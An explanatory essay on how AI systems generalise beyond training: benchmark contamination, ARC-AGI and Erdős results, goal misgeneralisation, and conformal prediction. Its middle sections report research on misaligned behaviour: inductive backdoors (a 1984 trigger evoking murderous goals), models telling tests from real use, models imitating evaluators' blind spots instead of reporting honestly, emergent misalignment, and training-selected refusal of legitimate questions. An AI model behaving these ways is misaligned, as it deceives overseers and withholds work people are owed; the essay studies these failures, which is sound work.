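Yang and colleagues knew exactly what their networks had trained on. Developers train the largest current systems on much of the public internet and rarely disclose the details. When such a system solves a problem, outsiders first have to work out whether the problem was new to it.

### How to tell whether a problem is new

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that records which are still open. GPT-5 helped by finding published solutions that Bloom didn't know about for ten of these problems, but it did not solve them itself. Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, had claimed in October 2025 that the model solved ten previously unsolved problems, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts.

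Testers can rule this out by using questions that nobody has published, or problems that nobody had solved when a model's training data ended. If a developer already has some of the questions, testers can compare its model's score on those with its score on the rest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a collection of hard maths problems managed by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 test problems in the hardest tier, with their solutions, and Epoch withholds the other 20. If an OpenAI model did much better on the 28 than on the 20, its score would be suspect.

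An unpublished question can still be of a familiar kind. Suppose a developer generates 100,000 practice puzzles in the style of a benchmark and trains a model on them. The benchmark's secret puzzles will then resemble the ones the model has practised. Testers can check for this by giving the model a second test that needs the same abilities in a different format. If the score rises on the first test but barely changes on the second, the model has probably practised the format.

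### New combinations of practised skills

Researchers can avoid guessing about the training data if they do the last stage of training themselves. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, wrote 40 programs that generate maths problems, trained Qwen language models on some of the problems, and tested them on three kinds of new problem:

- Harder versions of a training problem, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after practice on an eight-sided one.
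- Combinations of skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials after separate practice on whole numbers and on the roots of polynomials.
- Problems that look familiar but need a different approach.

For the last kind, one training problem is to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Going through the cases of one, two and three c's gives 30 + 60 + 40 = 130. The test problem is to count the words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The number of cases grows with n, but it is quicker to subtract the impossible strings from the total. Three letters give 3ⁿ strings, and only the three that repeat a single letter n times are impossible, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

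Reinforcement learning clearly helped with harder versions but much less with combinations, and it often left accuracy at 0% on problems that needed a new approach. These results are from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how well current systems do. They are better evidence about training, because they suggest that practising one method does not by itself lead a model to a different one.

Two studies from 2026 looked more closely at combinations. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on updating lists and other data structures. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on single steps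 usually improved the model at single steps, but didn't reliably improve it at combined tasks. Training on combined tasks improved both.

The difference was greatest when the model had to solve several branches separately and then merge them. Every version of the model was almost perfect at the single steps, but the accuracy of the one trained only on single steps quickly fell to nearly zero on longer combined versions of the task. This is partly because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 30 steps without a mistake only about 21% of the time, so a low score on a long task doesn't prove that the model cannot combine skills. But He and colleagues also found that single-step training gave little benefit as the number of switches between inserting and deleting increased, which suggests that the model needs training on the switching itself.

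Fu and Liu compared reinforcement learning with ordinary training on example answers. The better version of reinforcement learning usually gained one to six percentage points, except on the test with longer commands, where one of their two models doubled its score. When the models trained on example answers got a new combination wrong, they often reproduced a structure that was common in training. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency but did not eliminate it.

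All these models were small and trained on a narrow set of skills. The studies give reason to doubt that a system will combine two skills just because it has each one. They also suggest training on combinations as a remedy, but the same doubt remains for any combinations left out of training.

### Familiar problems in rare programming languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested larger models on 80 ordinary programming problems, such as adding two numbers or counting primes. The models had to write their solutions in languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. In Brainfuck, a program can only move along a row of memory cells, raise or lower a cell by one, read input, write output and repeat steps. To add two numbers, it has to lower one cell and raise the other until the first reaches zero. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning.

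Almost nobody uses these languages for real work, so developers have little reason to train models on them. On the code-sharing site GitHub, Sharma and Chopra counted about 685,000 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. The models received the full documentation for each language. A solution counted only if it passed all six tests for the problem.

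The top models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 had the best result in any of the five rare languages, solving nine problems (11.2%) in Befunge-98, where instructions sit on a grid and the program can run in any direction. GPT-5.4 had up to five attempts at each problem and saw the error messages after each attempt. With a single attempt, no model solved anything above the easiest of four levels. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

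So knowing an algorithm and having a manual for the language was not enough. But the languages are difficult as well as rare, and an experienced Python programmer would also struggle to write Whitespace. In an earlier study that Sharma and Chopra cite, worked examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, which is rare but closely related to Python. Testing models on an invented language as easy as Python would better separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

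Sharma and Chopra required the models to write each program directly. All five languages can express any computation, so a system that could write and test its own translator from Python to Brainfuck could in principle solve every problem that way. The scores also predate GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that produced most of the striking results of autumn 2026, so they don't establish a limit on current systems.

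### Puzzles and games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-2 is the second generation of Chollet's ARC puzzles. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that connects them and apply it to a new input. In an invented example, each input contains several shapes, and the output keeps only the shape with the most holes, painted in the colour of the smallest one. Counting holes and comparing sizes are familiar ideas, so the task mainly tests new combinations of them, like the example of the lemons in nets. At least two people solved each task, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports scores only for unpublished tasks.

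A leading model scored 3.0% in May 2025. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that by the end of that year the winner of a public contest with tight computing limits had reached 24% at $0.20 a task. OpenAI's own table gave 95.0% in September 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* attributes much of the early progress to "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution to the task at hand, gets feedback and improves it. This is decision-time search, with the worked examples in each task used to check solutions. Some competitive entries were networks with only seven million parameters and no earlier training on other data, so broad data was not essential at that stage.

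ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with simple turn-based games without instructions. The player tries actions and watches the screen to discover what the controls do, what the aim is and how to achieve it. Later levels add complications. The score depends on both finishing and using few actions. These tasks are more novel than those in ARC-AGI-2, because the player isn't given examples of a correct answer and must also work out the goal.

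When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out, the best model scored 0.37%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. ARC Prize later revised the best launch score to 0.50%. People could solve every game. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes each screen to the model and sends the model's chosen action back to the game.

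### What the two harnesses change

The Standard harness is the same for every company's model. From one request to the next, it keeps only the notes the model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. It preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and compresses the conversation when it gets too long.

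| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter harness, the requested reasoning effort made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run with the Standard harness cost $26,000.

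Neither harness gives the model any information about a game's rules, so Astra's higher score, 99.9%, is still evidence that it can work out unfamiliar games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers settings available to every customer fair, but not software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. Astra's lower score, 62.7% on the Standard harness, is the one to use for comparing companies. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on that same harness, though many reports compare this with Astra's 99.9%.

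The choice of harness had made older models look worse too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had completed any level after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved between moves. Some of the failure at launch was therefore probably due to a lack of memory rather than an inability to handle new games.

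ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected that models would still need more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games.

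In the Standard harness, Astra recorded objects, positions and plans in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3", where the 8 stands for a coloured mechanism. These notes look a lot like the operations over variables that Marcus thinks networks lack. They don't prove that the model's internal calculation works that way, but it may not have to if the system writes down its rules and then uses them.

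### Whether the games were still an unfamiliar kind of task

Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* includes these scores from October and November 2026:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
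| Mercury 3 Preview | 19 October | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |

Inkling 2 Small is 14 points behind GPT-6.2 on the grid puzzles and 97 points behind on the games. Different harnesses may explain some of that, but a model can evidently do well on one kind of unfamiliar puzzle and fail almost completely at another.

The leading models may have improved quickly because they became better at working out unfamiliar situations in general, or because their developers trained them on many games of this type. In the second case, the hidden games would be new examples of a familiar kind. ARC Prize also publishes some games for practice, but one contestant quoted by ARC Prize (2026) found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden ones.

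The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less usual way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, although his test can't show what Anthropic trained on. Greg Kamradt, who worked on ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

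The launch-week scores are the clearest evidence of how models handle an unfamiliar format, because nobody could yet have trained on it. They were close to zero, but the harness lacked memory, which makes them hard to interpret. A better test would give Astra or a later model a new type of task in the week the task appears, with the model's memory features switched on. ARC Prize says it is working on the next generation of tests. It also says that ARC-AGI-3 has fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra matches human intelligence in general.

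### Sixty-eight open problems in mathematics

Nobody can train a model on the solution to an unsolved problem. In August 2026 Bloom chose what he considered the most interesting and difficult open Erdős problems, and Epoch turned them into a benchmark of 68 conjectures. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, which makes it very hard to get a false proof accepted. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that they wanted a controlled test because, as Terence Tao had pointed out, companies announce successes without saying how many problems they tried, how much they spent or how much mathematicians helped.

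In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), every model got one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with $300 of computing, up to 72 hours of working time and no internet access. A pre-release version of Astra solved two, and four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in this run, but the result didn't count because it cost $405. With extra attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five in all, for more than $220,000 of computing.

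| Problem | Result | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 |

Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures all failed. Success depended heavily on the problem, but Astra solved two of the five in only one attempt out of three, so testing it once per problem would underestimate what it can do.

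Erdős Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. If a set has n members and the largest is N, its ratio is N/2ⁿ, which is 8/16 = 0.5 for the first set and 7/16 ≈ 0.44 for the second. Mathematicians had found sets with a ratio of about 0.22. Erdős conjectured that the ratio could not be made arbitrarily close to zero, but Astra proved that it can be. The proof doesn't show how large a set is needed to reach a given ratio.

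Such a result was new to everyone, but the ideas behind it may not have been. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that people had missed. Many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure and needed only routine techniques. The argument against problem 74 is elementary, and mathematicians have yet to study the five solutions properly.

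The low score may also understate the models' mathematical ability, because they had to write every step in Lean. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages as an ordinary proof and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a separate project, First Proof, in which mathematicians supplied ten problems they had solved but never published, and expert referees read the answers in ordinary language. At least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of them.

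By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026)). This is far more than Astra solved under test conditions, but the total doesn't show how many attempts failed. The published solutions will make the benchmark less useful, though Epoch can address this by comparing later models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended.

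### Research questions and what each side can claim

A maths benchmark supplies both the question and a way to check the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this by giving agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

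Two projects are very little evidence, and the researchers may have judged work on their own questions strictly. Still, the agents failed on the part of the task that had no automatic check, and a case like the half-eaten apple also lacks one.

The claim that learned rules never extend beyond the training data is now hard to defend. ARC Prize decided what would count as new before it tested Astra, and no training set contained a disproof of Erdős's 1931 conjecture. Marcus and Chollet can still say that models do best where developers have had time to practise the format, and that separately learned skills often fail to combine. Those who rely on broad data can point to how quickly several companies' models mastered the games, but if practice on similar games explains that speed, the data helped by making the games familiar.

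Supporters of decision-time search have their clearest successes in mathematics and games, where Lean rejects a false proof and a game shows whether an action worked. Those who think judgement is not optimisation can reply that mathematicians and game designers had already decided what counted as success. ARC-AGI-3 weakens that reply a little, because Astra had to work out the goal for itself. But each game still had one correct goal and confirmed it when the model completed a level, whereas a research project gives no such confirmation.

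## Do learned goals carry over to new situations?

After training, most agents get no confirmation that they are pursuing the right goal. They follow the rule they learned, and in a new situation that rule can still produce skilful behaviour aimed at the wrong result.

In reinforcement learning, two goals that call for the same actions in every training situation earn the same reward, so the reward gives no advantage to the intended one. Training improves the skills that both goals need, whichever goal the agent learns. In a new situation where the goals call for different actions, the agent may stay competent but pursue the wrong one. This failure, called goal misgeneralisation, can happen even when the reward is entirely correct, so it differs from a search exploiting loopholes in a flawed score.

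The word "goal" describes behaviour here. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a model if its behaviour achieves that goal well, whether or not anything inside the model represents it. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the model could pursue the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little extra training. Otherwise they count it as a lack of capability.

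### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first clear demonstration, using the computer game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward. The layout varied between levels, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels it was in a random reachable place. The agent still skilfully reached the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin.

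The number of coins collected can be a misleading measure of this failure, because an agent crossing a level often runs into the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava. When the trained agent missed a coin, it kept going right.

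Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and doing it in more levels helped further. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it in 55% of these levels, it misses the coin in only 0.9% of all training levels (45% of 2%). Such a small loss of reward can matter because the two goals otherwise earn the same reward.

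In another of their games, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth picking up. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It was pursuing keys for their own sake, although in training they had been a means to the reward.

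### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know at the start. It got a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a computer-controlled partner visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

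The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always used a wrong order. The agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, although its inputs included the rewards and penalties it had received so far. It could have stopped following and tried other orders.

When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. This failure of capability did less damage, because an agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, while the agent that competently followed the bad guide scored well below zero.

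### Predicting a goal from the training history

These experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not how to predict which goal it will learn. Brown and Young (2026) looked for a way to predict this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained twelve agents to each find one object, such as a red cross or a black ring, in small mazes. They then trained copies of these agents again, each with one of eight objects, making 108 agents in all.

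For the test, the researchers put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no training goal had, and ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs. Training had not determined how an agent should choose between two such objects, but the choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a single score for each agent. These scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

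Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect. Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second. A simplified version of Brown and Young's model shows why. Suppose an object's value is the sum of its shape's value and its colour's value. Training on an object raises both until they add up to 9, and shapes gain value twice as fast as colours.

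| Feature | After training on red crosses | After further training on red rings | After training on red rings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Ring | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Red | 3 | 5 | 3 |

At the start of the second stage, a red ring is already worth 3 because it is red. It needs only 6 more points, so the ring shape gains 4 instead of the 6 it would have gained without the first stage. The cross shape keeps all its value. The agent would therefore prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, even though its most recent training was on rings.

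The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It uses 57 adjustable numbers for 298 agents, including some that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 87.7% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. It was right in 79% of pairs on a measure that excludes runs in which the agent reached neither object.

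Brown and Young fitted the model to the same agents, which could have made these figures look better than they should. But when they held back a quarter of the training histories, their main measure of error rose only from 0.151 to 0.153, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3% of pairs. One that used both stages without their order was right in 87.1%, so the order made little difference overall.

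This is good evidence that learned goals can be predictable, at least in simple mazes. Brown and Young used only one type of network. They also trained only one agent for each history, so the experiment can't show how much an agent's goals depend on its random seed. Their model relies on objects that divide neatly into shape and colour, and a language model's aims may not divide so neatly.

### Training that selects among existing behaviours

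Language models also go through several stages of training. A later stage may teach a model something new or only change which of its existing behaviours it shows. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models to demonstrate the second possibility.

Researchers first trained a small language model on answers from two invented characters, Alice and Bob. The same questions appeared sometimes with the label A and sometimes with the label B. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers describe the model as a mixture of conditional policies, meaning behaviours that depend on the type of case.

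They then used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on these questions rose from 40% to 63%, and the model almost always answered as Alice. On questions labelled B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero, although the model could still answer the same questions when they were labelled A. When the researchers trained it on questions labelled B instead, it answered as Bob and refused the questions labelled A.

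In their mathematical version, each character has a score, and a higher score gives it a larger share of the answers. Training changes the score at the rate

share × (character's average reward − average reward of the whole mixture)

If Alice earns 0.6 on questions labelled A and Bob earns 0, an even mixture of the two averages 0.3. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. How either character answers questions labelled B has no effect.

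A third, fully helpful character who answered everything correctly would earn the same reward as Alice on label A. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two characters tie for the highest reward, the one that starts with the larger share increases its lead. If the fully helpful character started out rarer than Alice, training on label A would therefore make it even rarer relative to Alice.

In another experiment, the labels were years. One character answered questions labelled up to 2024 and refused later ones. Two others did the same with cutoffs of 2025 and 2026. Training on questions from 2025 made the model act mainly as the character with the 2025 cutoff, and further training on 2026 made it act as the one with the 2026 cutoff. Accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero throughout. A developer who regularly retrained such a model on recent cases would see it improve each time,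 but it would still refuse the next year's questions.

The researchers built these failures into their models. No character answered questions from 2027, so training could not have selected one that did. The experiments show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are in ordinary models. To fail this way, an ordinary model would also have to recognise the type of case without a label. That is plausible for at least one important distinction, since the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

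Narrow training can also change behaviour far outside the training cases. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a language model to give outdated names for bird species. On unrelated topics, it then answered as if it were the nineteenth century, for example citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. "Use old names for birds" and "write as someone from the nineteenth century would" both fit the training examples, and the model followed the broader rule.

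In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the film *Terminator 2*. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot. The training data contained no examples of those goals, so a developer who searched it for harmful answers would have found nothing to remove.

### Correct labels and honest answers

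A developer may want a model to report what it has learned about things that people cannot check. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether computer programs are correct, using programs simple enough that the engineers' labels are always right. The rules "give the true answer" and "give the answer the engineers would give" would then both score perfectly in training. But if a program had a bug too subtle for the engineers to notice, the first rule would lead to the answer "incorrect" and the second to "correct".

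Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that this kind of training cannot guarantee an honest model. They define an honest answer as the one the model itself treats as most probable. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The reward depends on the model's answers and on the evaluator's best judgement of them.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes on the training cases but would make some elsewhere.
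- The training method has no preference among models that do equally well on the training cases.

Both rules are optimal in training, so a training method that doesn't favour either one may return either. The theorem doesn't give the probability of each outcome, and the honest model might be the usual result. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the model describe the world in the same terms, so that every question has a clear meaning. Without this assumption, it would be hard even to define an honest answer.

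The problem is worse if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. If the engineers always overlook a certain kind of bug, and 2% of the training programs have it, a model that detects the bug and reports it scores 98%, while one that imitates the engineers scores 100%. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical conditions, that every fully capable model then imitates the evaluator. Random mistakes are less harmful because a model can't learn to predict them.

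The theorem would not apply to a method that broke one of its assumptions. Real training does have an inductive bias, which might favour honesty if reporting the truth takes a simpler rule than modelling the engineers' blind spots. This is unproven, and the bias could also favour modelling the blind spots. Developers might base part of the reward on what they find inside the model. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on this but offer no solution. The engineers could also plant subtle bugs and label those programs correctly, so that training would distinguish the two rules, but only for the kinds of bug they thought to plant.

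### Wide training and explicit instructions

CoinRun provides evidence for those who expect broad data to produce the intended rule, since changing a few levels made a large difference. Shah and colleagues had a similar result in a simple game in which an agent collects apples and avoids monsters, which shields destroy on contact. Agents trained on games of 25 steps almost always had monsters around, so they learned to collect shields. In games of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples.

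Agents trained on games of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like agents trained on games of 200. The longer games included periods without monsters, when apples gave a reward and shields did not. A developer could have lengthened the games without suspecting that shields were the problem.

It is hard to predict how much variety is enough. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner. As they enlarged the region, the agents improved but kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location no longer led them reliably to the cheese.

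Explicit instructions can also separate goals that would otherwise earn the same reward. If the instruction is sometimes "get the coin" and sometimes "go to the end", and the coin is not at the end, an agent that always runs right will lose reward. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that OpenAI's InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages that were very rare in its fine-tuning data. This suggests that it had learned something more general than how to respond to particular requests. But Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT as a case of goal misgeneralisation, because it gave informative answers even when they were harmful.

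*Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, provides more direct evidence that instructions affect the goal a model learns. Training a model to write insecure code without telling the user made it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. This did not happen when the requests in the training data asked for insecure code and gave an innocent reason, that it was for a computer security class.

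A model can still fail to apply an instruction to a new kind of case. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of sums with two unknown values. In each example, a question to the user about each unknown value came before the answer. The prompt also included an instruction to give the result when all the values were known. For 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher's output was "What's 6?"

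## Can a system recognise that a case is new?

Gopher's question about 6 was a false alarm, and a needless question usually does little harm. Treating a new case as a familiar one is more serious. A till that detected something odd about the half-eaten apple could call an assistant, even if it was no better at identifying fruit. Engineers call it abstention when a system declines to decide and passes the case to a person or another procedure.

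Abstention is useful under all five views. If training leaves the rule undetermined, or the rule fails away from the training data, abstaining limits the damage. Those who rely on broad data still need a plan for the cases the data missed, and a decision-time search should stop where its checker is no longer reliable. Even someone who thinks judgement is not optimisation could accept an automatic rule for routine cases if it handed over the rest. However, the detector that decides when to abstain is usually another rule learned from the same familiar data.

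### Confidence, disagreement and distance

The simplest detector flags a case as new when the classifier's highest probability is low. But a classifier divides 100% among the labels on its list, so a high probability means only that one label fits much better than the others. The half-eaten apple could easily get 98% for "apple".

Unfamiliar inputs can raise a network's confidence. With two labels, a network typically turns the difference d between their scores into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). Outside the training range, a ReLU network's scores change linearly as the input moves further away, so d often keeps growing. If d rises from 2 to 20, the confidence rises from 88% to almost 100%. Other unfamiliar inputs lower the confidence, because the network's output moves towards a constant.

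Another way to detect new cases is to train several copies of a network with different random seeds and flag the cases on which they disagree. This would have flagged some of the swapped sentences in the BERT experiment, but not the passive ones, because a shared bias led every copy to get almost all of them wrong.

A detector can also measure how far a new input is from the nearest training example, usually by comparing the numbers that the network computes internally. This method catches a photograph of a shoe more easily than one of a half-eaten apple. It depends on what the network has learned to represent. If a skin-cancer classifier mostly represents ink, an unusual tumour without ink may be close to thousands of harmless moles by this measure.

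### Conformal prediction with 99 cases

None of these scores comes with an error rate. Conformal prediction supplies one, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) shows that it works with any trained model. Suppose the supermarket kept 99 labelled photographs out of training and accepts an error rate of 10%.

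1. For each photograph, the computer subtracts the probability of the right label from 1. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
2. It sorts the scores and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90 as the threshold. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85.
3. For a new photograph, it keeps every label whose score would be at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 15%.

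If the classifier gives 70% to apple, 20% to pear and 10% to quince, the prediction set contains apple and pear. The till could charge the customer when the set has one label and call an assistant otherwise.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right label at least 90% of the time. This guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the 99 calibration cases, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, as *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right label. The guarantee holds even with a poor classifier, but the sets are then large and of little use.

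The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. For any one calibration set of 99 cases, the true rate varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) also points out that the guarantee is not conditional on the specific case. If one group of patients makes up 10% of the total, the prediction sets could miss the right diagnosis for every one of them and still meet the target. Engineers can calibrate groups separately, but only the groups they have thought of.

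A novel case breaks exchangeability because it is not another draw from the same source. The set for the half-eaten apple would probably contain only "apple", and no threshold could add "not ours to sell", so the till would charge for it.

### Relaxing exchangeability

Researchers have found several ways to weaken this condition. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a hospital that calibrates a model on equal numbers of infant and adult scans, then uses it where only 5% of patients are infants. If each kind of scan still relates to diseases in the same way, the hospital can restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration scores. An infant's score gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 and an adult's gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

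For a kind of patient who never appears in the calibration data, this ratio is infinite, and the formula returns a set containing every label. That amounts to abstaining, which is sensible. But whoever supplies the ratio must already know that the patient is of a new kind.

When conditions drift gradually, engineers can give recent cases more weight. Angelopoulos and Bates quote a bound on how much coverage, the share of sets that contain the right answer, can fall:

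coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 × (sum over i of wᵢ × εᵢ)

Here α is the error target, wᵢ is the weight of calibration case i, and εᵢ measures how far that case's distribution is from the new case's, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 99 cases at an equal weight of 1/100 and every εᵢ at 0.1, the bound falls from 90% to about 70%. With every εᵢ at 0.5, the bound is below zero, so it provides no guarantee.

Other methods use unlabelled examples from the new source. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) recalibrates using labels that the model assigns to these examples. This reduced the loss of coverage in image tests but made the prediction sets larger. The theory assumes a limit on how much the inputs have changed. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes further approaches,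 including some that calibrate on cases similar to the new one.

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about the change, but it needs to learn the right answer after each case. It adjusts the error target like this:

next target = current target + γ × (α − miss)

The miss is 1 if the last set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the target from 0.1 to 0.055, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises the target by 0.005. After 1,000 cases, the share of misses is at most 10.3%, no matter how the cases change.

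This is a guarantee about the average, so it may not help with the first case of a new kind. Chencheng Fang (2026) proves in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* that no method can do much better without assumptions about the change. An unexpected shift can put the right answer outside any bounded set the method has already chosen, so no method can limit the error rate of every single set. Fang's method instead keeps the average chance of a miss below the target at every point in time, with high probability.

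### Detecting a change without detecting the damage

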